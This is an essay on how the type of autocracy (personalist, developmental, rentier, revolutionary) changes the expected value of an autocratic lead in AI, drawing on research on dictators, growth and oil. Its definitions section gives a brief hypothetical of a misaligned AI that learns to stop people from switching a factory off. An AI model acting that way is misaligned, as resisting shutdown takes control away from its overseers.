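# How the Type of Autocracy Changes the Expected Value of Its AI Dominance

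## What is being compared, and how do autocracies differ?

An autocracy is a state whose citizens cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. These states can differ in almost every other respect. Both Singapore and Democratic Kampuchea fit the definition. In Singapore, the People's Action Party has governed without a break since independence and presided over one of the fastest rises in income on record. In Democratic Kampuchea, the Cambodian state that the communist Khmer Rouge ran from 1975 to 1979, between one and a half and two million people died.

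Arguments about artificial intelligence often treat autocracy as a single outcome. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance", in an essay quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Other writers treat the matter as an open question but still ask about only one autocracy. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong by a citizen of neither China nor the United States, asks what life would be like for an outsider if either government controlled artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly whatever people can). One commenter replies that the Chinese Communist Party would share the gains more evenly than American business would. Another points to the police state in Xinjiang and the weak checks on China's top leader. These replies are compatible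 because a government can look good in what its rulers want, which the first reply concerns, and terrible in whose welfare they count or who could stop them, which the second concerns.

How much, then, does the value of an authoritarian lead in AI depend on which autocracy holds it?

### The same AI in two sets of hands

Suppose a one-party state whose leaders care about economic growth has a superhuman AI, one that is better than the best people at practically all intellectual work and reliably tries to do what its operator wants. The leaders ask it for cheap energy, better medicine, more productive factories, a stronger army and less political opposition. Dissidents would do badly, some minorities probably would too, and the party would stay in power for as long as it liked. Most of the population, and perhaps most foreigners, could still end up far richer and healthier than they are now.

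By 1976, the Khmer Rouge leadership had emptied Cambodia's cities, abolished money and sent the population to grow rice under guard. The essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites one of their slogans as an example of dogmatic certainty: "Angkar is an organization that cannot make mistakes". Angkar ("the Organisation") was the party's name for itself. If these leaders had been given the same AI system, nothing in its design would have softened their programme. It would have supplied what the regime lacked, such as competent administrators, reliable informers and an army able to hold off the Vietnamese forces that overthrew it in 1979. The essay makes the same point about Stalin: "an AI aligned with Stalin probably won't usher in utopia".

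The first half of this contrast is more doubtful than the second. A party may pursue growth because it wants people to prosper, or because it needs productive workers, taxpayers and soldiers to survive. These motives lead to similar policies in an ordinary economy, but could lead to very different ones once machines do the work and the fighting. Philosophers call what an agent wants for its own sake its terminal values, and what it wants as a means to something else its instrumental values. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that terminal values matter more as technology advances, because what happens then depends less on natural accidents and incapacity and more on what powerful agents want. That seems right, but the historical record consists of what rulers did under constraint, and it is hard to tell from that alone which of their wishes were terminal.

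### Terms for the comparison

AI dominance means a lead in AI large enough for its holder to override all other states and all domestic opponents. A state would have it if, for example, its AI systems could disable every rival's nuclear forces before anyone could retaliate. Writers on AI safety use a similar concept, "decisive strategic advantage". One commenter on the June 2026 LessWrong post *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* defines it as an "unassailable and uncounterable ability to project force and will", and adds that people who invoke it have mostly not examined it. The same commenter considers a smaller lead, for instance in industrial capacity, that would leave an enemy able to strike back with nuclear weapons. A ruler with such a lead would still have to bargain with foreigners, so the outcome would depend less on the ruler's own wishes.

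Intent-aligned AI reliably tries to do what its operator wants, even when that is harmful. If a general asks it for a plan to starve a city, it produces an effective one. Misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. For example, a system trained to keep a factory running might learn to prevent anyone from switching the factory off. Only misaligned AI involves an engineering failure, but both kinds can lead to disaster, because intent alignment does not guarantee that the operator has good character.

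Lock-in is a state in which nobody can displace a set of values or rulers any longer. A dictator would have achieved it if his machines were still enforcing his rules centuries after his death. Past tyrannies ended, at the latest, when the tyrant died and his heirs quarrelled or changed course, and lock-in would remove that limit on the damage.

Expected value is the sum of the values of possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

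E[V] = p₁V₁ + p₂V₂ + … + pₙVₙ

Expected value weights each possible outcome by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of saving a hundred lives, with nothing saved otherwise, has an expected value of ten lives. Putting an expected value on "an autocracy achieves AI dominance" therefore requires assumptions, usually unstated, about which autocracies might achieve it and how each would behave. The result is especially sensitive to rare cases when the outcomes follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few extreme cases account for much of the total. Earthquakes are the standard example, since a handful of very large ones release most of the energy.

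### Authoritarian and totalitarian rule

Political scientists have classified autocracies for decades, mostly to explain how they fall and what replaces them. The oldest distinction still in use comes from Juan Linz's 1964 article on Franco's Spain. Scholars then tended to see two stable kinds of government, democratic and totalitarian, and Spain fitted neither. According to Linz and Stepan's *Modern Nondemocratic Regimes* (1996), Linz called Spain's a third kind, authoritarian, which differed from totalitarian rule in pluralism, ideology, mobilisation and leadership.

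In an authoritarian regime, some independent groups survive, typically a church, business owners and parts of the army, although they do not answer to voters. The rulers have what Linz called a mentality, a set of attitudes about order or nation, rather than a worked-out doctrine. They mostly prefer that people stay out of politics. The leader's power has no clear legal limits, but insiders can predict quite well what he will do. In a totalitarian regime, the party has destroyed nearly every organisation it does not run, and an official ideology describes a reachable utopia. The regime drafts the population into its own associations and treats private life with suspicion. The leader is unpredictable even to those nearest him. By 1937, five of the nine men who had sat on Stalin's Politburo in 1930 were dead or missing.

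Linz deliberately left terror off this list of four. He later explained in *Further Reflections on Totalitarian and Authoritarian Regimes* (2000) that Cuba and East Germany had persuaded him that totalitarian rulers need not kill on the Soviet scale. His classification is based on how completely rulers organise society, so estimating how many people they kill requires separate evidence.

The scheme was also coarse. Using published freedom ratings for 1978 to 1987, Linz and Stepan counted 125 countries that were not democracies. Only nine had the worst possible score in every year, which left 116, or 93 per cent, in the single category "authoritarian". They therefore added two types. Post-totalitarian regimes, such as Hungary in the 1980s, keep the official ideology after the leaders have stopped believing in it, and the party elite, tired of living in fear, imposes some limits on the top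 leader. In sultanistic regimes, such as Haiti under the Duvaliers or the Philippines under Marcos, one man rules as he pleases. He mixes public money with his own, staffs the state with relatives and cronies, and has no ideology that even his own officials take seriously.

Some later writers place these types on a spectrum from open to closed societies, as *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* does with democracy, authoritarianism and totalitarianism. The spectrum is useful, but sultanistic rule has no obvious place on it. A sultanistic ruler may be as arbitrary as Stalin yet have no plan for remaking humanity, which is important when considering what the ruler would do with a superhuman AI.

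### Party, army, strongman or royal family

Most statistical work now classifies autocracies by which group holds power. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), identified 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million inhabitants. They classified each regime by who controlled policy, the choice of leaders and the security services: a ruling party (dominant-party), the officer corps acting as a body (military), a royal family (monarchy) or a narrow group around one individual (personalist). Some regimes are hybrids of the dominant-party, military and personalist types, and two smaller categories cover the rest. One of these is oligarchy, which includes places such as South Africa before 1994, where elections were competitive but most people could not vote.

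Geddes and colleagues classify a regime as military only if other officers can constrain the dictator. They look for evidence such as who commands the security apparatus and whether he has had fellow officers killed or jailed. A general who faces no such constraint counts as personalist, along with civilian strongmen. In a rival data set, a regime counts as military if the dictator is or ever was in the military.

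Geddes and colleagues define a regime as the rules, often unwritten, that determine which group leaders come from and whose interests the leadership represents. Iran shows why they chose this definition, because it has been an autocracy since 1925 but has had two regimes in that time. Under the monarchy, the shah decided policy with a few advisers he had chosen himself. After the 1979 revolution, a new elite of clergy and Guard commanders took over, arrested many of the old elite, and made very different choices at home and abroad. A scale that records only how undemocratic a country is would miss most of these changes. For the same reason, Geddes and colleagues count a coup as a change of regime when officers from one ethnic group replace a junta from another in a country where ethnicity divides politics, even if both juntas are equally undemocratic.

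These categories do not rank regimes by harshness, and personalist rule is not simply a stronger form of autocracy. On Polity, a widely used scale of how democratic a state is, monarchies usually score lowest, followed by dominant-party regimes, while military and personalist regimes tend to score somewhat higher. Personalist rule has also become more common. Dominant-party regimes were the most common type for most of the period, but their number fell by about half at the end of the Cold War, and by 2010 personalist regimes rivalled them in number.

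### Measuring one-man rule

Leaders often gather power over years, and a yes-or-no label can't show that gradual change. Wright's *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule* (2021) uses dozens of recorded features of dictatorships to estimate party dominance, military rule and personalism as quantities that can change from year to year. All three were unrelated to the usual measures of how democratic a country is.

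Researchers who study growth and war most often distinguish autocracies by how personalist they are, and much of the evidence on autocracies uses this division. In a personalist autocracy, one person or a tiny circle holds power without effective checks from a party, army or legislature. In an institutionalised autocracy, a party, officer corps or other body can constrain and replace the leader. In *The Personalist Penalty*, Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) give Singapore under the People's Action Party as an institutionalised example and Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) under Mobutu Sese Seko as a personalist one. They find that where autocracies grow more slowly than democracies, the personalist regimes account for the shortfall.

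Scholars agree much less on how to measure a ruler's personal power than on how to measure autocracy itself. *An index of personal power* lists three approaches. Some researchers record legal or practical constraints on the executive, others record how far a single leader dominates the regime, and others rely on an expert's overall judgment. Blattman and colleagues compared six measures. One is based on the offices a ruler holds and his freedom from party and army, another gives weight to his control of the security forces, and a third counts the branches of government that can veto a change of policy. Correlations between pairs of these measures ranged from 0.12 to 0.46 and were mostly near 0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For eight measures of autocracy, the range was about 0.73 to 0.92.

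The six measures agree on clear cases such as Pinochet's Chile, which they all treat as personalist, give or take a few years. But they disagree about China under Mao and about Iran under both the shah and the ayatollahs, and two measures that Geddes, Wright and Frantz built disagree with each other on Iran. China and Iran are large and consequential states, and an argument about AI in the hands of an ideological dictator would rely on cases like Mao's China. A finding about "personalist regimes" may depend on whether a researcher's measure classifies Mao's rule as personalist.

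### Four dimensions behind the everyday labels

Outside political science, people sort autocracies by more familiar names. A developmental autocracy pursues growth and public goods, usually for pragmatic reasons. In a kleptocracy, rulers use the state mainly to enrich themselves and their supporters. In a theocracy, religious authorities or religious law have the final word over policy. A revolutionary regime took power by overthrowing the social order and aims to remake society according to an ideology.

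The labels classify autocracies by different criteria, so two or three can apply to the same state. "Developmental" and "kleptocratic" describe a regime's aims. "Theocratic" describes who or what holds final authority. "Revolutionary" describes both how a regime came to power and its ambition. Four underlying dimensions distinguish autocracies more clearly.

- **Who can check the leader?** This is the line between personalist and institutionalised rule.
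- **What do the rulers want?** Possible answers include national wealth, private wealth, obedience to God, a classless society and simply staying in office.
- **Where does the state's income come from?** A rentier state lives mainly on outside income such as oil revenue, and little on taxing its own citizens' work. Its rulers can neglect those citizens at less cost to themselves.
- **Whose welfare counts?** At one end, rulers give some weight to everyone they govern. At the other stands an exclusionary ideology, a belief system that justifies restricting, persecuting or eliminating certain categories of people.

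Linz's scheme covers the first two of these through leadership and ideology. The categories of Geddes and colleagues cover the first and part of the fourth, since they are based on which interests the leadership represents. Neither scheme sorts regimes by income. Here is how six regimes are classified.

| Regime | Who can check the leader? | What do the rulers want? | Where does the income come from? | Whose welfare counts? |
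|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore since 1965 | Ruling party and cabinet | Growth, order, continued party rule | Taxes on a trading economy, returns on state investments | Citizens broadly; migrant labourers much less |
| China since 1978 | Party elite, much less so under Xi Jinping | Growth, national power, continued party rule | Taxes, state firms, land sales | The majority broadly; Uyghurs, Tibetans and dissidents far less |
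| Zaire under Mobutu, 1965–97 | Hardly anyone at home; foreign backers at times | Private wealth, staying in power | Copper and cobalt, loans, aid | Family, clients and home region |
| Iran since 1979 | Clerical bodies and Revolutionary Guards, to a disputed degree | Islamic rule, regional influence, survival of the system | Oil and gas, with substantial taxes | Loyal Shia Muslims first; Baha'is and dissidents last |
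| Saudi Arabia | Senior princes until about 2017, few people since | Dynastic rule, religious standing, lately a post-oil economy | Mostly oil | Royals, then citizens; the Shia minority less, migrant workers least |
| Democratic Kampuchea, 1975–79 | Almost no one outside Pol Pot's small circle | An agrarian communist utopia, national purity | Forced rice growing, Chinese aid | Poor Khmer peasants in theory; city people, Vietnamese and Cham Muslims not at all |

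Mobutu and Pol Pot look alike in the first column, and a data set that recorded only checks on the leader would put them close together, but their aims were very different. Mobutu wanted palaces and foreign bank accounts. A superhuman AI could have provided these while taking very little from the rest of the world, though it might also have removed his need to pay anyone else. Pol Pot's aims required remaking every person in the country. Saudi Arabia and Zaire both relied on income from oil or mineral exports, which made it possible for their rulers to neglect the population. But the Saudi monarchy spent heavily on schools, clinics and public salaries for its citizens, while Zaire's roads and hospitals fell apart.

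The dimensions are distinct but correlated. Using veto players to measure personalism, Blattman and colleagues find that personalist regimes collect less tax relative to the size of the economy than institutionalised ones. This correlation could arise because rulers with no checks on them tax badly, or because easily obtained revenue helps rulers remove those checks. Comparing kleptocracies with developmental states, for example, therefore does not isolate the effect of the rulers' aims.

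### Regimes that fit two types, or change type

Iran is the best-known example of a regime that doesn't fit neatly into one type. Linz found it hard to classify because it combined the ideological drive of totalitarian rule with the limited pluralism of authoritarian rule, and held regular elections in which incumbents often lost. In everyday terms it is both a theocracy and a revolutionary regime, with substantial oil income. Saudi Arabia combines a royal family, religious law and a rentier economy. Linz classified it separately from modern authoritarian regimes because its rulers claim obedience by tradition. Suharto's Indonesia, which Linz considered authoritarian with a sultanistic streak, raised incomes for three decades while the president's children acquired stakes in much of the economy. It was both developmental and kleptocratic, and whichever label a researcher picks will shift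 the average for that group.

A single state can combine different types of autocracy at the same time. Linz quotes Alexandra Barahona de Brito, who observed in a study of South American military governments that the regimes as a whole left room for parties and legal forms, while units inside the armed forces followed a totalitarian logic, especially in Argentina. If such a state acquired a powerful AI, the consequences would depend a good deal on whether the finance ministry or the intelligence service ran it.

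A country's type of autocracy can also change. Cuba went through nearly every type on Linz's list in one lifetime. A revolution overthrew its sultanistic dictator, the new government had become totalitarian by the 1970s, and by the 1990s it was drifting into a post-totalitarian phase, with tourist enclaves and reluctant tolerance. China has changed even more. Under Mao it was a revolutionary regime whose leader could turn crowds of students against his own party. After 1978 it became the standard example of a developmental autocracy, and in 2000 Linz classed it as post-totalitarian. Blattman and colleagues still count China after Mao among the relatively institutionalised autocracies, but write that Xi Jinping, like Vladimir Putin in Russia, has systematically removed institutional checks to rule by personal influence and decree. A forecast about Chinese AI based on the party as it was between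 Mao and Xi would therefore overestimate how many people in the government can say no to its leader.

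## Why do some dictatorships develop their countries and others loot them?

A dictator can enrich himself by taxing a growing economy or by stripping a stagnant one. Most theories attribute this choice to how long he expects to rule and whether the people around him could replace him, rather than to his character.

### Bandits who stay

In the 1920s, the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his subjects heavily and pocketed much of the money. He also used his army to suppress bandits, and most of his subjects apparently preferred him to the bandits. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) asked why anyone would prefer a ruler who stays and keeps taking their money to bandits who rob them and leave.

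Olson's answer begins with a "roving bandit," who takes everything he can carry because the next gang will take whatever he leaves. People who expect such raids produce little, so there is soon little to steal. A "stationary bandit" settles in one place, keeps other thieves out and steals every year. He collects more in the long run if he takes only part of what people earn, because they then keep working and investing. He also gains by providing order and other public goods that raise their incomes. Olson calls this stake in the territory's prosperity an "encompassing interest."

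Olson compares the stationary bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, but the ruler's interest in growth has limits. Suppose he collects a third of national income in tax. A dollar he spends on irrigation pays off for him only if it raises national income by at least three dollars, so he will skip a project that would return two. He will also raise taxes until a further increase would shrink the economy enough to reduce his revenue. Olson argues that a democratic majority would stop earlier, because its members lose wages as well as tax revenue when the economy shrinks.

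A dictator's incentive to protect businesses rather than loot them depends on how long he expects to rule. If a factory is worth ten million dollars and pays one million a year in tax, a ruler who expects to last thirty years gains more by leaving it alone, while one who expects to last three gains more by seizing it. Even a secure ruler can't fully reassure investors, because no court can hold him to his promises and nobody knows who will succeed him. Olson concluded that rapid growth under dictators lasts for only one or two rulers. China's growth has since outlasted three changes of leader, which suggests that a ruling party can provide some of the continuity Olson thought autocracies lacked.

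The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), objected that Olson's theory treats the ruler as something close to a profit-maximiser, and gave Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. Olson does allow for rulers who want armies and prestige more than palaces, and such rulers still need revenue. But the need for revenue doesn't explain why the Khmer Rouge abolished money.

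The other problem is that outsiders can't observe how long a ruler expects to last. Lee Kuan Yew governed Singapore for thirty-one years, and Mobutu governed Zaire for just as long. Lee's government built public housing, schools and a port, and courted foreign manufacturers. Mobutu's government seized foreign-owned farms, shops and factories in the 1970s and handed many of them to politicians and friends, who often sold the stock and let the businesses fail. A defender of Olson could reply that Mobutu stole because he expected a coup at any moment. Perhaps he did, but the theory is hard to test if its defenders can always appeal to a ruler's private fears.

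### Insiders who can fire the leader

*Making Autocracy Work* (Besley and Kudamatsu, 2007) considers who could remove the ruler. In its model there are two groups of citizens, and the leader comes from the group in power. He divides a budget between the groups and always favours his own. He also chooses between a policy that benefits everyone and one that earns him a private gain, such as a bribe. A good leader does not want the private gain, while a bad leader will take it if it is large enough. Some members of his group, the "selectorate", can dismiss him. These might be a politburo or a circle of senior officers.

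Once the leader has chosen the bad policy, the insiders know what he is. Dismissing him gives them a chance of someone better, but it also starts a contest for power that the other group might win. They will dismiss him only if

(1 − q) × S < π × B

Here q is the probability that their group keeps power after removing him, S is what they would lose if the other group controlled the budget, π is the share of potential leaders who are good, and B is the benefit of good policy.

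Suppose B is 10, π is 0.3 and S is 20. The insiders' expected gain from replacing a bad leader is then 3. If they are 90 per cent sure of holding on to power, their expected loss is 2, so they replace him. If they are only 50 per cent sure, their expected loss is 10, so they keep him however badly he governs. A bad leader will often choose the good policy if he expects the insiders to dismiss him otherwise, but he has much less reason to if he knows they won't risk it.

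Stability therefore helps for a different reason than in Olson's theory. Insiders can risk threatening the leader only if they feel secure themselves. This would explain Mobutu's survival, which Besley and Kudamatsu mention as a puzzle for earlier theories. His clients owed him their positions and had good reason to fear what would follow his rule. In Singapore, by contrast, the People's Action Party could change prime ministers in 1990 and 2004 with little risk of losing office.

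This only works if the insiders are hard to intimidate or buy, though they don't have to be benevolent. They can't discipline a leader who can repress them without consequence. Bribery is easier when there are few of them, since five generals cost less to bribe than five hundred party officials.

To test the theory without picking cases that suited it, Besley and Kudamatsu identified successful autocracies by their results. They ranked 313 regimes, including democracies, by growth in income per person, and counted the 35 autocracies in the top fifth as successful. In any given year, successful autocracies had a 13 per cent chance of changing leader, compared with 7 per cent for unsuccessful ones and 26 per cent for democracies. The link between turnover and success held for growth but not for health or education. Besley and Kudamatsu suggest that insiders may tolerate poor public services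 because they can afford private ones. They present the link as a correlation because turnover and performance influence each other in their model.

Their account of China after Mao's death in 1976 illustrates the mechanism. Members of the Politburo, the party's top committee, were unhappy that Hua Guofeng wanted to continue Mao's policies, and power passed gradually to Deng Xiaoping. In the late 1980s the Politburo pushed out two party general secretaries, partly over economic policy and partly because they had tolerated student protests. The party stayed in power throughout, and in 1989 it did so by sending the army against demonstrators in Beijing. In the model's terms, that massacre helped keep q high, because the security that let insiders discipline their leaders came partly from violence against everyone else.

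In Guinea, by contrast, income per person fell by an average of 0.67 per cent a year under Ahmed Sékou Touré, yet he stayed in office from 1958 until his death in 1984. The ruling party's political bureau was supposed to choose his successor, but army officers seized power about a week after he died and dissolved the party. The party's leaders would have been right to fear losing everything if they had removed him themselves.

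Some successful dictatorships don't fit this explanation. In Spain, Franco could name his own successor and no faction seriously challenged him, but he still abandoned a failing economic policy after 1957. Besley and Kudamatsu also find little evidence that anyone inside Park Chung Hee's regime in South Korea could credibly threaten to remove him. They suggest that pressure from protesters, or the rulers' own preferences, may explain these successes.

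### The personalist growth penalty

Blattman and colleagues test a related idea on far more countries. In the raw data for 1961 to 2010, average annual growth was 2.4 per cent in democracies, 2.31 per cent in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37 per cent in personalist ones. Over fifty years, an extra percentage point of annual growth makes a country 64 per cent richer than it would otherwise have been.

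Raw averages can mislead, because countries with strongman rulers may differ in many other ways. Blattman and colleagues therefore estimate a regression on a panel of up to 179 countries from 1960 to 2010:

log income per person = a × autocracy + b × personalist autocracy + income in each of the past four years + country effect + year effect + error

The number a is the difference between institutionalised autocracies and democracies, and b is the additional difference when an autocracy is personalist. The country effect removes the influence of permanent features of a country, such as geography, and the year effect removes worldwide booms and slumps. The equation includes past income because regimes often change during a crisis, and a new government would otherwise be credited or blamed for the effects of a recession that had already begun.

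The study first tested whether autocracy in general reduces income. Under five of eight codings of autocracy, income fell by 0.5 to 0.8 per cent in the first year after a move away from democracy. The study then examined personalist regimes separately, using six measures of personalism in seven combinations.

| Measure of personalism | Income relative to institutionalised autocracies, first year | Statistically significant? |
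|---|---|---|
| Offices held and freedom from party and army (first coding of autocracy) | −0.99% | Yes |
| Offices held and freedom from party and army (second coding) | −1.10% | Yes |
| Veto players | −0.86% | Yes |
| Geddes and colleagues' regime categories | −0.64% | No |
| Geddes and colleagues' year-by-year index | +0.12% | No |
| Constraints on the executive | +0.06% | No |
| Concentration of legal power in the presidency | +0.23% | No |

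The penalty is clear in three of the seven combinations, the only three in which personalist autocracies do significantly worse than democracies. Institutionalised autocracies never differ significantly from democracies. The overall pattern holds under many changes to the sample and the source of income data.

The possible causes of the penalty depend partly on the measure used. When Blattman and colleagues use the measure based on offices held, personalist regimes have lower private investment but not lower public investment, and they have more riots. This fits the idea that investors fear a ruler whom no party or legislature can stop from taking their property. When they use the measure based on veto players, the differences are in school enrolment, child mortality and civil war. Productivity is lower in personalist regimes on both measures. Unchecked rulers may also make worse decisions,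 because subordinates are afraid to bring them bad news and owe their jobs to loyalty more than skill. Inflation, trade and market reform show little relation to the type of autocracy.

These regressions can't establish that personalist rule causes slow growth. They could do so only if, after controlling for a country's recent income, nothing else that affects its later income also influenced its type of regime. But a leader might foresee a collapse in export prices and purge his rivals before it arrives. His country's past income wouldn't reflect the coming slump, so the regression would wrongly attribute the slump to the purge.

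Because of the country effects, the estimates also come almost entirely from countries that changed type. If a measure treats Singapore as institutionalised for the whole period, Singapore's extraordinary growth has almost no influence on the result. Institutionalised autocracies and democracies may also perform differently even though the estimates show no significant difference between them. In the first combination, the margin of error allows a gap of more than half a per cent in either direction, about as large as the original penalty for autocracy. The data also stop before Xi Jinping came to power, so they provide no direct test of how his removal of checks has affected China's economy.

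### Skill, luck and the benevolent autocrat

Growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies, so autocracies produce most of the growth miracles and most of the disasters. Many people conclude from Singapore and China that a wise ruler without constraints can achieve what an elected one cannot. *Benevolent Autocrats* (Easterly, 2011) attributes part of this idea's appeal to a mistake about probability, in which people see that most growth miracles happened under autocrats and infer that most autocrats produce miracles.

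If good and bad autocrats caused this variation, growth should differ a lot between leaders and be fairly steady within each leader's time in office. Easterly split the variance of yearly growth into these two parts. Across 150 countries from 1858 to 2004, differences between leaders accounted for 45 per cent of the variance under autocracy and 55 per cent under democracy. In a second data set, starting in 1952, the shares were 29 and 55 per cent. These results suggest that autocrats matter less than elected leaders, contrary to the usual assumption. But when Easterly restricted the second data set to 75 countries with complete records, the share was slightly higher for autocrats, at 59 per cent against 54.

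Part of the apparent difference between leaders is also luck, because a few good years can dominate average growth over a short term in office. Easterly simulated growth rates that no leader had influenced and assigned them to the actual terms of autocrats. In the longer data set, average growth varied between these leaders with a standard deviation of 3.98 percentage points, compared with 5.72 in the actual data. In the shorter data set, the figures were 2.94 and 3.29, so chance alone could produce most of the spread. Easterly does find that leaders have some effect, but a decade of rapid growth is weak evidence that a particular ruler is gifted.

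He is also sceptical that some autocratic systems are much better than others, since lasting differences between countries explain only about a tenth of the variance in autocracies' yearly growth. This is compatible with the personalist penalty because growth within a typical autocracy varies so much from year to year, with a standard deviation of more than five percentage points. If half of all autocracies were personalist and grew 0.94 points more slowly than the rest, that gap would explain less than 1 per cent of the yearly variance but would still produce a very large difference in income after fifty years.

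Easterly thinks the evidence best fits a third explanation, that democracies cope better with outside shocks such as falling commodity prices. But autocracies are also poorer and more prone to war, and the link between autocracy and volatile growth often weakens once he accounts for such differences.

Comparing the same ruler at different times is another way to separate the person from his circumstances. Nyrup (2020), in *The Myth of the Benevolent Autocrat?*, used data on cabinet members to estimate how far the elite around each autocrat could constrain him over the course of his rule. The same dictator presided over better economic results when he was more constrained, and only constrained dictators suffered politically after a severe recession. Differences in character between rulers can't explain this pattern, although a ruler may also change with age or face harder times. Improvements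 in infant mortality and primary schooling were related only to an organised civil society, not to constraints from the elite. This is consistent with Besley and Kudamatsu's finding that discipline by insiders is associated with growth but not with health or education.

### Growth on paper

All of this research relies on growth figures that governments mostly compile themselves. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, checked them against satellite measurements of light at night, which usually increases with economic activity and is hard to fake. The comparison covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the paper. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more GDP growth than democracies. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35 per cent, so a true rate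 of 2 per cent is reported as 2.7 per cent.

Martinez controls for many differences that might make light track output differently in autocracies, such as having different industries or less electricity. The pattern of the discrepancy also suggests manipulation, because it grows when governments have more reason to exaggerate. An earlier draft of his paper gives the examples of years of low growth, the run-up to elections and the period after a country loses eligibility for foreign aid. In the Harris School of Public Policy's interview *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, he says the inflated figures are concentrated in public investment and government consumption. Autocracies report trade more honestly because their trading partners publish figures too.

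A correction of this size would matter most for the comparison with democracies. If it applied to the whole period that Blattman and colleagues studied, average growth in institutionalised autocracies would fall from 2.31 to about 1.7 per cent, well below the 2.4 per cent of democracies. Growth in personalist regimes would be about 1 per cent, so the penalty for personalist rule would shrink but remain. Blattman and colleagues also checked whether personalist regimes understate their output, which could create a false penalty, and found no consistent evidence that they do.

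The most successful dictatorships would also show fast growth after the correction. A reported growth rate of 8 per cent would become about 6 per cent, which still doubles incomes in twelve years.

### What growth reveals about a ruler

Sustained growth shows that a government can keep order, build infrastructure and avoid ruining its currency. It also suggests that the rulers stood to gain from prosperity or had reason to fear failure. It is much weaker evidence that they cared about the people who became richer.

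Besley and Kudamatsu's model makes this last point precise. Let λ be the probability that a bad leader chooses the good policy anyway. After seeing good policy, the insiders should put the probability that the leader is good at

π / (π + (1 − π) × λ)

Suppose one potential leader in ten is good. If insiders watch leaders so closely that 90 per cent of bad ones also govern well, good policy raises the probability that this leader is good from 10 per cent to only 11 per cent. If only 10 per cent of bad leaders would govern well, the probability rises to 53 per cent. Good results are therefore least informative about a ruler's motives where institutions work best, as in Singapore or in China between Mao and Xi. They are more informative about an unchecked ruler like Franco, although luck is then a serious alternative explanation.

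How rulers treat people who can neither enrich nor threaten them is a better test of benevolence than growth rates, which contain almost no information about that treatment.

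## What happens when a ruler does not need the population's labour?

Oil states come close to that test, because a ruler who sells oil can grow rich while most of his subjects add little to the treasury. The theory of the rentier state began with Hussein Mahdavy, who wrote mainly about Iran in 1970. Rent means income from owning something scarce, beyond what it costs to produce. If a barrel costs ten dollars to extract and sells for seventy, sixty dollars is rent. As Ross (2001) explains in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Mahdavy required only that these rents be substantial and come from abroad. Hazem Beblawi later added that the money must go directly to the state and that only a few people help to generate it. A country that depends on coffee exports would not meet Beblawi's conditions, since coffee takes many workers to grow and private growers usually receive the money.

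Giacomo Luciani, who edited a book on rentier states with Beblawi in 1987, argued that a government funded by taxes has to bargain with the people who pay them, while one funded by oil does not. Historians trace the early parliaments of England and France partly to such bargaining. Jill Crystal found that the discovery of oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to their merchants. The political scientist John Waterbury was unconvinced, because heavy taxes in the Middle East had often provoked revolts but hardly ever demands for democracy.

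Oil revenue might protect an autocrat by letting him keep taxes low, but he can also spend it on patronage, such as government jobs and subsidies, or on repression, such as police and informers. Patronage leaves many of the people he governs better off, low taxes let them keep more of their income, and repression makes their lives worse.

### Does oil keep autocrats in power?

Ross tested the theory on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He used each state's fuel exports as a share of GDP to predict its democracy score five years later, on a scale from 0 to 10. He controlled for income, religion, earlier score and membership of the mostly rich OECD. States with more oil became less democratic. One as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait would lose about 1.5 points. Mineral exports had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not, which fits Beblawi's point about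 labour.

Ross then added measures of the three mechanisms, one at a time. If oil works through low taxes, for instance, its estimated effect should shrink once he accounts for taxes.

| Mechanism | What Ross measured | Linked to less democracy? | Reduction in oil's estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low taxes | Share of revenue from personal and corporate taxes | Yes, when the share is low | 17% |
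| Patronage | Government consumption as a share of GDP | Yes, when it is high | 7% |
| Repression | Military spending as a share of national income | Weakly, when it is high | 6% |

Most of the effect remains unexplained, and the measures are crude. Government consumption includes the wages of both useful teachers and idle officials, and armies also prepare for foreign wars. The link with taxes faded when Ross looked two or three years ahead instead of one.

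A bigger problem is that oil-reliant countries may be autocratic for other reasons. In a badly governed country with little industry, oil will make up a large share of GDP because the rest of the economy is small. Comparing each country with itself over time avoids some of this problem. When Ross did this, in a check reported in a footnote, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant, but most of his other variables weren't significant either.

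Haber and Menaldo (2011) made this kind of comparison in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, using data going back to 1800. They found no tendency for countries to become more autocratic as they relied more on natural resources, and many of their estimates suggested the opposite. They also examined 53 resource-reliant countries individually. As resource income rose, democracy tended to fall in eight of them and rise in nineteen, while the other twenty-six showed no clear pattern.

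Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that oil's effect on democracy depends on the period. Before the 1970s, a few Western companies took most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better contracts on the companies. By one estimate the paper cites, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and at five times the rate of those producing at least $500 of oil per person.

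Andersen and Ross also object to comparing oil states only with their own past. Oil states became more democratic after the mid-1970s, but the rest of the world democratized much faster, and a study of oil states alone would miss the difference.

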